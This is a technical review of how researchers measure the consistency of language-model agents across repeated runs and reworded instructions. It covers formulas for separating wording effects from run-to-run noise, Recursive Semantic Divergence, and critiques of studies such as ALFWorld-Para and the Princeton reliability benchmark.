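How a tester describes a run can matter more than the choice of distance measure. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) examine whether coding agents work similarly on different tasks. They reduce each run to 12 numbers, such as its length and the share of steps spent editing files. They then train a model to predict success from these numbers and calculate how much each number raised or lowered the prediction for each run. An agent's score is the average similarity between its runs' lists of contributions.

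Six agents scored between 0.07 and 0.83. When Banerjee and Raichura put the 12 numbers on a common scale and compared them directly, the same agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the large gap between commercial and open models disappeared. A consistency score therefore means little without a description of what the tester compared.

### Subtracting run-to-run variation

Whichever distance a tester chooses, it will include run-to-run variation. To subtract this, the tester runs each wording several times and calculates three averages: the disagreement between runs with different wordings, $D_{AB}$, and the disagreement among runs with the same wording, $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$. The part due to wording is

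$$E = D_{AB} - \frac{D_{AA} + D_{BB}}{2}$$

Suppose that, averaged over many tasks, two runs produce different plans 30 percent of the time when their wordings differ, 20 percent when both use the first wording, and 24 percent when both use the second. The average for runs with the same wording is 22 percent, which leaves 8 percentage points due to wording. Reporting the full 30 percent would make the effect of wording look almost four times as large.

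When each comparison simply records whether two plans are the same or different, the formula has a useful property. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of runs that follow plan *i* under the two wordings, then two runs with different wordings agree with probability $\sum p_i q_i$, and two runs with the first wording agree with probability $\sum p_i^2$. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

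*E* is therefore zero only when both wordings produce the same mix of plans. An agent that checks identity 90% of the time under either wording scores 0, while one that always checks under the first wording and never under the second scores 1.

Squaring makes moderate effects look small. If the rate of identity checks falls from 90 percent under one wording to 60 percent under another, *E* is only 0.09, even though four times as many customers go unchecked. An average of 0.08 could mean that the plan changes completely in 8 percent of tasks and not at all in the rest. Alongside the average, a tester should therefore report results for individual tasks and the rate of any important step under each wording.

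*E* can't be calculated from one run per wording. With five runs of each, a tester has 25 pairs with different wordings and 10 pairs within each wording. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* similarly includes repeated runs of the unchanged problem to measure how much results vary by chance. Repeated runs are still needed when the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its choice of words, is set to zero. Rabanser and colleagues used zero temperature wherever the model allowed it and still expected some variation from sources such as rounding errors and the load on shared servers.

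### Recursive Semantic Divergence

Abichandani and colleagues set out to measure how disagreement builds up over the rest of a run. They call their measure Recursive Semantic Divergence. It adapts an idea from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Two states are *bisimilar* if they bring the same immediate reward and lead to states that are themselves bisimilar. Turning this all-or-nothing definition into a distance gives

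$$d^*(s,s') = |R(s) - R(s')| + \gamma\, W_{d^*}\big(P(\cdot \mid s),\, P(\cdot \mid s')\big)$$

*R* is the reward and *P* gives the probabilities of the possible next states. *W* is the average distance between the next states when they are matched to make that average as small as possible. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later differences. The definition is recursive because the distance between two states depends on the distances between the states that follow them.

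Three changes turn this into a measure for language-model agents. First, the state becomes the full conversation history, including tool calls and their outputs.

Second, Abichandani and colleagues compare actions instead of rewards, since a deployed agent usually has no reward to compare. They borrow from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. The distance *d* between two actions is 0 if each entails the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. For tool calls, entailment means the calls do the same thing.

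Third, the favourable matching of next states gives way to independent draws. The result is

$$U(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[d(a,a')\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s_+,s'_+)\big]$$

where *a* and *a′* are the actions chosen in the two states, $s_+$ and $s'_+$ are the states that follow, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the agent's possible choices. The third change is what makes the formula a measure of consistency. Under favourable matching, the distance from a state to itself is always zero, because every possible future has an identical partner. Independent draws correspond to running the agent twice from the same point, and those runs may differ. Writing out the recursion for a single state gives the definition of Recursive Semantic Divergence:

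$$U(s,s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, d(a_t,a'_t)\right]$$

Abichandani and colleagues set γ to 0.8, so the score can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. In one of their examples, an agent books a hotel and then a flight in one run, reverses the order in the other, and confirms both at the end of each run. The first two steps count as contradictions and the last as agreement, so the total disagreement is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8. By the same method, comparing the four-step subscription plan with a version that drops "verify" gives 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, if different actions count as contradictions. The harmless change of order scores higher than the missing identity check. The comparison also stops when the shorter run ends, so an extra deletion at the end of the longer run would add nothing to the score.

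**The learned estimate.** Nobody can calculate this average exactly, because there are too many possible conversations. Abichandani and colleagues train a small neural network to estimate it. They collected 30 runs on each of 13 tasks from τ²-Bench and eight runs on each of 29 tasks from ToolSandbox, another test collection for agents. GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs of actions. The network converts each history *s* into a list of numbers, φ(*s*), and estimates the distance between two histories as

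$$\hat{U}(s,s') = \alpha\big(\|\phi(s)\|^2 + \|\phi(s')\|^2\big) + \beta\,\angle\big(\phi(s),\phi(s')\big)$$

The double bars denote the length of a list treated as an arrow, ∠ is the angle between two arrows, and α and β are fixed weights. Training adjusts the network to reduce the gap between its estimate and a target, which is the labelled disagreement over the next three steps plus the network's own discounted estimate for what follows. The angle between an arrow and itself is zero, so the estimate for a single state is $2\alpha\|\phi(s)\|^2$. The trained network can produce this score partway through a conversation without any further runs, which also makes the score practical as a training reward.

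**The bound on disagreement.** A low score limits how often two runs can disagree. The score is the average total disagreement, and totals can't be negative, so few pairs of runs can lie far above the average. Markov's inequality makes this precise. If *D* is the total disagreement between two runs, then for any threshold δ

$$\Pr(D \geq \delta) \leq \frac{U(s,s)}{\delta}$$

The chance that the agent's next actions contradict each other is at most *U*. If *U* is below 0.25, at least a fraction 1 − 2*U* of the agent's possible next actions are equivalent to one another. A *U* of 0.1 therefore means at most a 10 percent chance of an immediate contradiction and at least an 80 percent chance that the agent takes its most common kind of action. The second guarantee does not apply above 0.25, and a 25 percent chance of contradiction at the next step is enough to bring *U* to that level.

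These guarantees hold for the true score, not for the network's estimate. Abichandani and colleagues prove that the two differ by no more than the sum of two worst-case errors, one from labelling the actions and one from compressing the history, divided by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.8, this multiplies the errors by five. GPT-4.1 labelled 97.6 percent of identical tool calls as equivalent, but it labelled 2.3 percent as contradictions, which is the largest error possible. Because the bound uses worst-case errors, it is then at least 5, the full range of the score, and so guarantees nothing about the estimate.

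Recursive Semantic Divergence compares two runs from one state, so by itself it measures run-to-run variation. Because the user's message is part of the state, two wordings of a request create two starting states, $s_A$ and $s_B$. The recursion already covers pairs of different states, so a tester could calculate $U(s_A,s_B)$ and subtract the average of $U(s_A,s_A)$ and $U(s_B,s_B)$, as with any other distance. Markov's inequality would still apply to $U(s_A,s_B)$ before the subtraction. If $U(s_A,s_B)$ were below 0.25, the agent's most common kind of first action would be the same under both wordings.

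In the learned version, the subtraction removes every term except $\beta\,\angle(\phi(s_A),\phi(s_B))$, so the angle between the two histories would be the estimated effect of wording. The existing network isn't suitable for this because Abichandani and colleagues trained it on runs that started from the same state and then drifted apart. It wasn't trained to ignore differences in the opening request, so it could produce a large angle just because the two requests use different words. A tester would need to check that each pair of wordings describes the same task, then retrain the network on pairs of runs that start from those wordings.

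## How repeatable are agents when the input does not change?

Run-to-run variation, the baseline for judging any effect of wording, depends heavily on both the model and the job.

### Why identical runs differ

Much of the variation is deliberate, because at a temperature above zero the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, which should make two runs on the same input identical, but they often differ because the probabilities change slightly from run to run.

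The same input can produce different outputs because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, and the timing of the chip's parallel processors can both change the order in which the model's sums are done. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

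*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested a question-answering agent that searched a fixed collection of documents, so its tools always returned the same results. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 70B still averaged 2.3 different action sequences over five runs of the same question, and GPT-5 averaged 1.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated a single sequence every time.

Outside such a controlled setting, the tools vary too. A web search may return different pages an hour later, and a simulated customer may answer the same question in different words. Providers can also update a hosted model without changing its name. These changes all count as run-to-run variation, even though the model may be responding sensibly to a different page or reply.

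### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark in which an agent browses the web, reads files and runs code to find a short factual answer. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. The protocol called for five runs of each task with the original instructions and five with instructions that GPT-4o had paraphrased to imitate hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In further runs, tools failed at random or data arrived in a different format. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, don't offer a zero-temperature setting, so their scores include variation from ordinary random sampling.

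On GAIA, agents often succeeded in one run and failed in the next. The *Benchmark* page for GAIA on the study's Princeton University dashboard shows outcome consistency between 0.58 and 0.84. With five runs per task, a score of 0.84 means that 17 to 25 percent of tasks had both successes and failures, depending on how evenly the runs split, and a score of 0.58 means that 44 to 66 percent did. Three of the four agents that scored 0.84 solved between 68.5 and 79.2 percent of tasks. The fourth solved 12.9 percent, so its consistency came mostly from tasks it failed in every run.

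The agents' steps also varied. All 15 agents were more consistent in the types of action they used (scores of 0.71 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.53 to 0.79). Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and conclude that agents choose actions more reliably than they order them. But part of the gap may come from the measures, because a missing or extra step lowers the order score more than the type score even when the remaining steps stay in order, as in the subscription example.

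GPT-5.5's steps were the least repeatable of any agent on GAIA, scoring 0.71 for the types of steps and 0.53 for their order. On the airline tasks, it scored 0.88 for types and 0.82 for order, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. An airline agent has a short list of tools and a written policy, whereas a web search can start almost anywhere. A baseline measured on one kind of task therefore can't be used for another.

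Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run, but they didn't test this. Two other things could also explain the result. Weak models can have consistent outcomes by failing every time, and many of the Gemini and Claude models took far more actions on harder questions, which gave their runs more chances to diverge.

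Task success rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Overall reliability is an average of consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence. It improved moderately on airline tasks and barely on GAIA. A language model that judged the airline transcripts found markedly fewer rule violations in recent models. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

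### Rewording compared with other disturbances

Models differed more in how well they handled paraphrases than in how well they handled tool failures or format changes. On GAIA, the ratio of success on paraphrased instructions to success on the originals ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The corresponding ratio was at least 0.91 with changed formats, and at least 0.95 with tool failures for 14 of the 15 agents.

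Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical faults but not with a rephrased request, but their fault test was mild. Their software was set to disrupt a fifth of tool calls, but in their code outline it automatically retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of success. Only about 2 percent of calls would return an error to the agent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

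The paraphrases weren't all pure rewordings either. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. An agent could sensibly take fewer steps to answer that version.

Small samples also make it hard to tell an effect of wording from chance. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a success rate of 60.3 percent and a paraphrase ratio of 0.87. Like the figures for GPT-5.5, these are consistent with three runs per task rather than five. If there were three runs, GPT-5.2 succeeded 47 times in 78 runs with the original wording and 41 times with paraphrases. It had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks even when the wording stayed the same, so a difference of six successes isn't much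 more than run-to-run variation could produce. Chance can also change how models rank. In Mehta's data, ranking four models by one randomly chosen run per question gave a different order from the full data 29.3 percent of the time.

The study's larger gap for plan stability is that it compares the agents' steps only between runs with identical instructions. When the instructions are paraphrased, it compares only success, so none of its twelve metrics shows whether a rewording changed the order of an agent's actions or made it skip an identity check.

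### Do agents with unstable plans fail more often?

Agents that repeat their steps tend to succeed more often. Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each model on each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The temperature was 1.0, and the simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input. When a model's tool sequences on a task were at least 90 percent similar, 90.2 percent of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent when the sequences were less similar.

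Some of this link between similarity and correctness is built into the scoring. A run counted as correct only if the agent called every tool that Yagubyan considered necessary, so omitting one lowered both scores. Deliberately vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, also had a lower average similarity than the rest (0.79 compared with 0.89). A vague request has several reasonable plans, and some of them may be scored as incorrect because the list of required tools is fixed.

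Yagubyan also found that 60 percent of divergences began in the first two tool calls. This is less surprising given that even the hard tasks took only three calls on average.

Mehta's study is larger and tries to account for question difficulty, which it bases on the average success of all four models tested. Each model answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions come from HotpotQA and require the agent to combine facts from two documents. Mehta compared questions on which a model's ten runs followed at most two different action sequences with those on which they followed four or more. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on the more consistent group.

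| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 |

### Cause or sign of difficulty?

Comparing questions of similar difficulty shrinks the gap in most cells, so much of the overall link exists because hard questions make agents both wander and answer incorrectly. After Mehta adjusts for difficulty more finely, part of the link remains for three of the models but disappears for Claude. The adjustment is imperfect because each model's own success is part of the difficulty score and some groups contain fewer than ten questions.

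On hard questions, the link between consistency and accuracy seems to reverse for three of the four models because they often repeat a wrong answer. Part of this reversal comes from grading errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the official answer was "Pasek & Paul". Under a more lenient grading rule, all four models were more accurate on the questions they answered consistently. Mehta still judged about 70 percent of the consistent failures to be real errors.

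A better way to test whether repeatability causes success is to make the agent more repeatable and see whether it succeeds more often. Mehta did this on 20 questions by lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero. The average number of different action sequences over five runs fell from 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama and from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini, but Llama's accuracy stayed at 82 percent and Gemini's at 75 percent. Claude's accuracy didn't change either, and GPT-5's fell by two points. An older model, GPT-4o, gained nine points in a separate test. With so few questions, only a large effect would be visible, but there is no sign that more repeatable agents generally succeed more often.

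Variation can determine whether a single run succeeds, as in the two Django runs that diverged at token 94, but it can help as well as hurt. Among the hard questions on which a model followed four or more sequences, 39 percent had at least one correct run. Removing the variation would push an agent toward its usual plan, which helps only if that plan is good.

In Mehta's study, taking the most common answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Majority voting would have corrected many of the errors if most were random slips, so the small gain also suggests that most were not.

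Disagreement between runs can still warn that an answer is wrong. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the consistency of its runs identified the wrong one 65 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 48 to 55 percent for the model's stated confidence. Most of the useful signal came from agreement among the answers. Agreement on the second action alone was close to chance as a predictor for GPT-5 and Llama, and only slightly better for the other two models.

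### Repeating the same mistake

An agent can also be wrong in the same way every time. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 software bugs to fix, with five attempts at each. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, but only 44 percent of its fixes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the bugs, it submitted five fixes and all five failed. Those bugs account for 68 percent of its failed runs. The same share was 80 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 16 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which more often submitted nothing.

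Mehta concludes that the agents repeat their initial misreading of a bug. Failed fixes for the same bug were far more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs, but any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same code, so comparing the failed fixes with successful ones for that bug would have been a stronger test. The text of GPT-5's failed fixes overlapped by only 27 percent on average, so they were related but not identical.

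Which model looks most consistent depends on the measure. Claude's runs varied least in length, but its commands and fixes differed widely between runs, with a similarity of 0.13 for each. Gemini's run lengths varied more than twice as much, but its commands and fixes were the most similar, at 0.32 and 0.42. Claude fixed the most bugs, succeeding in 65 percent of its runs, despite the variation in its steps.

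### The newest models

The most recent models in these agent studies date from spring 2026, but Google DeepMind has since tested newer ones on simpler problems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a strict score requires a model to answer correctly across both repeated attempts and variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 percent on the strict score. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4 percent.

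The strict score can't serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of wording, because it combines failures on an identical question with failures on a variant. The choice of questions also affects the score. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, and 73 percent of the wrong answers in the final test involved interpreting images. They left out tasks with tools so that the results would reflect the model alone. The exam therefore measures whether answers are correct, not how often GPT-6.2 Astra would repeat a plan.

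## How much does rewording an instruction change what agents do?

Rewording a request can reduce an agent's successes by more than half or by almost nothing, depending on how its developers trained it and which words change. Nearly all the evidence concerns success rates and final answers. A few measurements cover intermediate steps, but none compares whole plans.

### How far success falls

Kim and colleagues turned their household instructions into a test called ALFWorld-Para. It runs in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores through text. At each step, the agent reads what is in view and which actions are possible, then picks one. It has 50 steps to finish a job such as putting a clean mug in a cabinet. The original instructions all come from 12 templates, and developers normally train and test agents on the same templates.

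The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write 29 types of paraphrase for each of 226 instructions, for a total of 6,554. Two types change only the names of objects, either by adding a word ("hardcover book") or by using a synonym ("novel"). Nine change only the rest of the sentence, for example by using another verb or turning the command into a question. The other 18 combine one change of each kind. The rooms, the possible actions and the program that checks for success stay the same.

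Kim and colleagues tested five general-purpose models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They also tested eight specialized agents with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, trained on ALFWorld tasks with reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the 13. GiGPO and PPO are two of the training methods.

| Agent | Original wording | All paraphrases | Object names kept | Word added to name | Synonym for name |
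|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 80.7 | 63.8 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 82.1 | 60.1 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 54.0 | 29.0 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 5.9 |
| Specialized agent, GiGPO (7B) | 95.8 | 61.8 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
| Specialized agent, PPO (1.5B) | 56.5 | 27.1 | 45.7 | 34.6 | 2.9 |

Every agent lost between 21 and 52 percent of its original success rate on paraphrased instructions. The losses also changed how the agents ranked and reduced the GiGPO agent's lead over Qwen3, a model twice its size, from 13.7 percentage points on the original wording to 1.7 on the paraphrases. A developer who compared the two only on the standard test would have greatly overestimated the benefit of specialized training.

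Each figure for paraphrased instructions comes from almost 20,000 runs, so run-to-run variation can't explain losses of this size. But the overall figure depends on the mix of paraphrases. Ten of the 29 types replace the names of objects with synonyms, and these cause most of the loss. With fewer of them, the same agents would have shown a much smaller loss.

Larger models' success rates fell less on office tasks. Gupta tested two 2024 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. When Gupta altered the task descriptions, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9 to 88.1 percent and GPT-4o's from 95.0 to 88.8 percent.

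Gemini's percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs each. Gupta tested two agent designs with and without simulated tool failures and ran each combination twice, so each task accounts for eight of the 160 runs. Two tasks that always failed after rewording would be enough to cause the entire drop. The altered descriptions also contained distractors and mid-task corrections, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing. The decline was steepest at a milder level of change, which used only synonyms, reordered constraints and different date formats.

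Gupta's list of failures includes agents that closed support tickets they should have escalated. That change of plan affects the customer, but Gupta doesn't link it to any particular wording.

The Princeton study of 15 newer models paraphrased instructions in the style of hurried users and found losses ranging from none to a third. Such averages can hide changes in opposite directions, as a robot experiment in *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) shows. The experiment compares two ways of asking a robot to place one object in a given position relative to another. The wordings name the objects in a different order and use different words for the position. Across three models, one wording led to a stable placement 12.2 percentage points more often than the other.

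The difference was far larger for some requests. For the request to put mustard to the right of a box, 20 of 24 runs succeeded with one wording and 2 of 24 with the other. In a scene with cubes, the average difference was zero because each wording did better than the other for some positions.

### Why synonyms cause failures

In ALFWorld-Para, seven types of rewording that kept the object names, such as polite requests and new verbs, made little difference to the specialized agents. Rewording the instruction as a question or a hint caused larger losses, and replacing the name of an object was much worse. The GiGPO agent succeeded 89 percent of the time when the paraphrase kept the original names and 12 percent of the time when it used synonyms.

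Missing word knowledge can't be the main reason the agents do badly on synonym tasks. Kim and colleagues tested whether practicing on 12 templates had made the agents forget, for example, that a novel is a book. They took all 111 alternative names from the paraphrases and asked each model which of ALFWorld's 82 object labels each name referred to. Guessing would be right 1.2 percent of the time. The 7B models chose correctly nearly 80 percent of the time, and specialized training made almost no difference. The 1.5B models were right only about 50 percent of the time, yet their specialized versions did about as badly on synonym tasks as the 7B agents.

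Another possible explanation is that the agents never found the object, so the researchers looked at every step where the target was in view and not yet picked up. The specialized agents picked it up at more than 90 percent of these steps when the instruction used the original name, but at only 20 to 56 percent when it used a synonym. Most of these agents could have said that a novel is a book, but they often left a visible book where it was when the instruction called it a novel.

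These percentages are calculated per step rather than per run, so an agent that passes a book twice and takes it the third time scores 33 percent, even if it then finishes the job. The low success rates show that many agents didn't recover in this way.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents have trouble linking the word in the instruction to the object in front of them. The quiz made this easy by listing every label. In the simulated home, an agent asked for a novel sees something labeled "book" but can't rule out an object labeled "novel" in an unopened drawer. Looking in a few drawers first is reasonable, but running out of steps without ever going back for the book is not. When the researchers used a small program to replace the synonym with a label the agent had already seen, success rates partly recovered, which supports their explanation.

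General-purpose models also did worse, so specialized training doesn't fully explain the drop. Mistral Small 3 succeeded on 77 percent of paraphrases that kept the original names and 44 percent of those that used synonyms.

Paraphrases also lowered scores in a second environment, a simulated science laboratory, by 10 to 20 percent for four specialized 7B agents. The average score was 50.9 with the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 when only the action was reworded, and 29.9 when synonyms were used for the objects.

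A support agent faces a similar problem when a customer says "my plan" and the matching database field is labeled "subscription". The support agent usually has more clues than an ALFWorld agent, such as a price or a renewal date, so the ALFWorld results may overstate the difficulty for support agents.

### Changing the words compared with changing the layout

Zhang and Guo also found that wording matters more than presentation. They tested ten models, from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on school arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions that require combining several documents. One prompting style had the model reason in writing before answering, and the other had it use the ReAct cycle of thoughts, actions and observations. Including some repeats, they tested 68 combinations of model, question set and prompting style.

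Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting and distractors did. They had the larger effect in 64 of the 68 configurations. These figures cover answers to questions with a known solution, not success at tasks like canceling a subscription.

A paraphrase usually alters more of the text than a formatting change does, which could by itself explain the gap. Zhang and Guo measured each change by edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Paraphrases averaged 0.48 and formatting changes 0.08. To make the comparison fairer, they sorted the variants in each configuration into ten bands by edit distance and kept equal numbers of both kinds from each band. If a band held 12 paraphrases and 5 formatting changes, they kept 5 of each.

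This procedure, called severity matching, barely changed the gap, which was 18.9 points before matching and 19.7 after. Three other measures of size, including the change in length, gave similar figures. The amount of altered text therefore doesn't explain the gap. Run-to-run variation probably doesn't either, since it should raise both rates by about the same amount and mostly cancel out in the difference.

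Severity matching can't correct for paraphrases that change the question. A small model, Qwen2.5 3B, wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and Qwen2.5 7B checked them. Fixed rules produced the layout changes and distractors, and a program confirmed that every number and unit was still there. If the small model turned "twice as many apples" into "two more apples" and the checker missed it, the agent's new answer would be correct, but the study would count the change as sensitivity to wording. Such mistakes are much more likely in paraphrases and synonyms than in layout changes and distractors, so they widen the gap between the two groups.

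Several of the study's other results suggest that 20 points is too high as a general estimate:

- The gap shrinks to 11.1 points in the 48 configurations that don't test a Qwen model. The 20 Qwen configurations must therefore average about 40 points.
- Zhang and Guo predicted that the gap would appear when a capable model faces manageable questions, and tested this on a new model, Qwen2.5 14B. The average gap was only 1.1 points where they expected one and 0.4 points where they didn't.
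- The test of that prediction also used 28 of the older configurations. Only 14 of these had a positive gap, which is hard to reconcile with 64 of 68.
- When a second language model judged a sample of the answers again, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 configurations, little better than a coin toss.

As in the ALFWorld tests, new words did more damage than new sentence structures. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

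### What happens to the steps

Zhang and Guo examined 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5 14B to see where paraphrased and original runs diverge. The first action usually stayed the same. From the second step on, the agent's written thoughts resembled those in the original run less closely after a change of wording than after a change of layout. The difference was 5.6 points at the second step and about 9 points at the third and fourth. They call this pattern "stealth divergence". For instance, an agent might start both runs with the same search for a film, then reason differently about which of its actors the question means.

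The evidence that rewording an instruction changes the agent's plan is weak. Different thoughts can lead to the same action, and the study doesn't report whether later actions changed. Only one of the three prompting styles in this part of the study involved any actions. Changes of wording caused longer divergences than changes of layout, but only by a sixth of a step on average. Among the original ten models, this extra length appeared in school arithmetic but not in competition mathematics or on the document questions.

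The record of which objects agents picked up in ALFWorld is better evidence because it captures an action the task requires, but it covers only that action. Neither ALFWorld nor the mathematics questions include a precaution like the support agent's identity check, so these experiments can't show whether rewording makes an agent skip one while still completing its task.

### Are larger models less stable?

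*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* reports that a model's size doesn't predict its stability and that larger models tend to be more fragile. The study tested seven models on 19 problems in subjects such as physics, economics and statistics. Each model answered eight versions of each problem once. A response counted as stable if its similarity to a reference solution hardly changed. The models used no tools, so the results concern written solutions, not agents' actions.

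Three families included a smaller and a larger model:

| Family | Smaller model | Stable responses | Larger model | Stable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 30B | 79.6% | 235B | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 | 70B | 50.7% | 405B | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss | 20B | 27.0% | 120B | 64.5% |

The larger model was less stable in one family and more stable in the other two. The claim that larger models are less stable has slightly more support on a second measure, the average change in score, where the larger Hermes model also does worse than the smaller one. The larger gpt-oss model is still more stable than the smaller one. The study lists ten pairs of models that differ significantly in robustness, and the two models in each pair come from different families.

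The stability rates also appear to include two versions of each problem that shouldn't count, an unchanged repeat and one with a contrasting scenario, because the rates match 152 responses per model (19 problems in eight versions). The contrasting scenario lowered every model's average score, but according to the study, that version doesn't strictly preserve the meaning. Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1.

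These data can support the claim that a bigger model isn't automatically more stable, but not the claim that size makes models fragile. In ALFWorld, the larger general-purpose models generally lost a smaller share of their successes. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost 43 to 46 percent, the two with 14 billion lost 23 to 27 percent, and the one with 24 billion lost 21 percent. Kim and colleagues caution that the smallest models also did worst on the original wording, which makes it hard to separate sensitivity to wording from general unreliability.

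### Does the scoring exaggerate the effect?

Some of the measured sensitivity to rewording comes from how researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each, and found two common scoring methods unreliable. One uses only the probability the model gives to each answer option, and the other requires the answer to match an expected form. Both can mark a correct answer wrong if a template leads the model to phrase it differently.

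Rewording an instruction can appear to change accuracy greatly when much of the difference comes from how answers are scored. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 appeared to range from 25 to 90 percent depending on the prompt template. When a language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On competition mathematics, where the automatic scorer recognized equivalent expressions, it gave similar results to the language model judge.

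This objection doesn't apply to every agent experiment. In the ALFWorld and office tests, a program checks the state of the environment, such as whether a book is in the side table, so the wording of the agent's reply doesn't affect the result.

The objection is more serious for studies that compare texts. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of language models, warns that a test's result depends partly on how similarity is scored. A low score may only mean that two outputs express the same meaning in different words.

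Word overlap is an especially misleading measure of plan stability. In *Joint Evaluation of Compliance, Planning, and Consistency under Paraphrase*, Bibra, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek factual questions in several wordings. Answers to different wordings of the same question had an average overlap of only about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek's wording varied most, but it was also the most accurate on questions that required several steps, so its varied wording is weak evidence that its plans changed.

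The effect remains with better scoring. People also read 12 answers to each of 300 questions used by Hua and colleagues. For 27 percent of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The share was 48 percent on a set of difficult science questions. A question counts if just one of the 12 templates changes the result, so two randomly chosen templates would disagree less often.

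### Do the paraphrases keep the task the same?

A good agent can look unstable if the paraphrases used to test it change the task. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for robot policies in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. Claude Opus 5 wrote their paraphrases, and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected those it judged to change the meaning. One of the researchers then read the 240 paraphrases used in the experiments, without knowing which type each one was, and checked whether a robot that did exactly what the original instruction required would also have done exactly what the paraphrase required. By this standard, 78 of the 240 changed the task, even though Claude Sonnet 5 had approved them.

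Removing those 78 paraphrases changed the results little. On one group of tasks, the full set had lowered the performance of a policy called OpenVLA by 38.0 percentage points, and the remaining paraphrases lowered it by 35.7. On another group, the drop shrank from 36.8 to 31.8 points. Paraphrases that changed the task caused a larger drop in that second group, 55.8 points, but most of the overall loss came from paraphrases that the researcher had judged equivalent.

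One person made all the judgments, knew what the researchers hoped to show, and recorded no reasons. The check is still useful because it recalculates the losses instead of only counting bad paraphrases.

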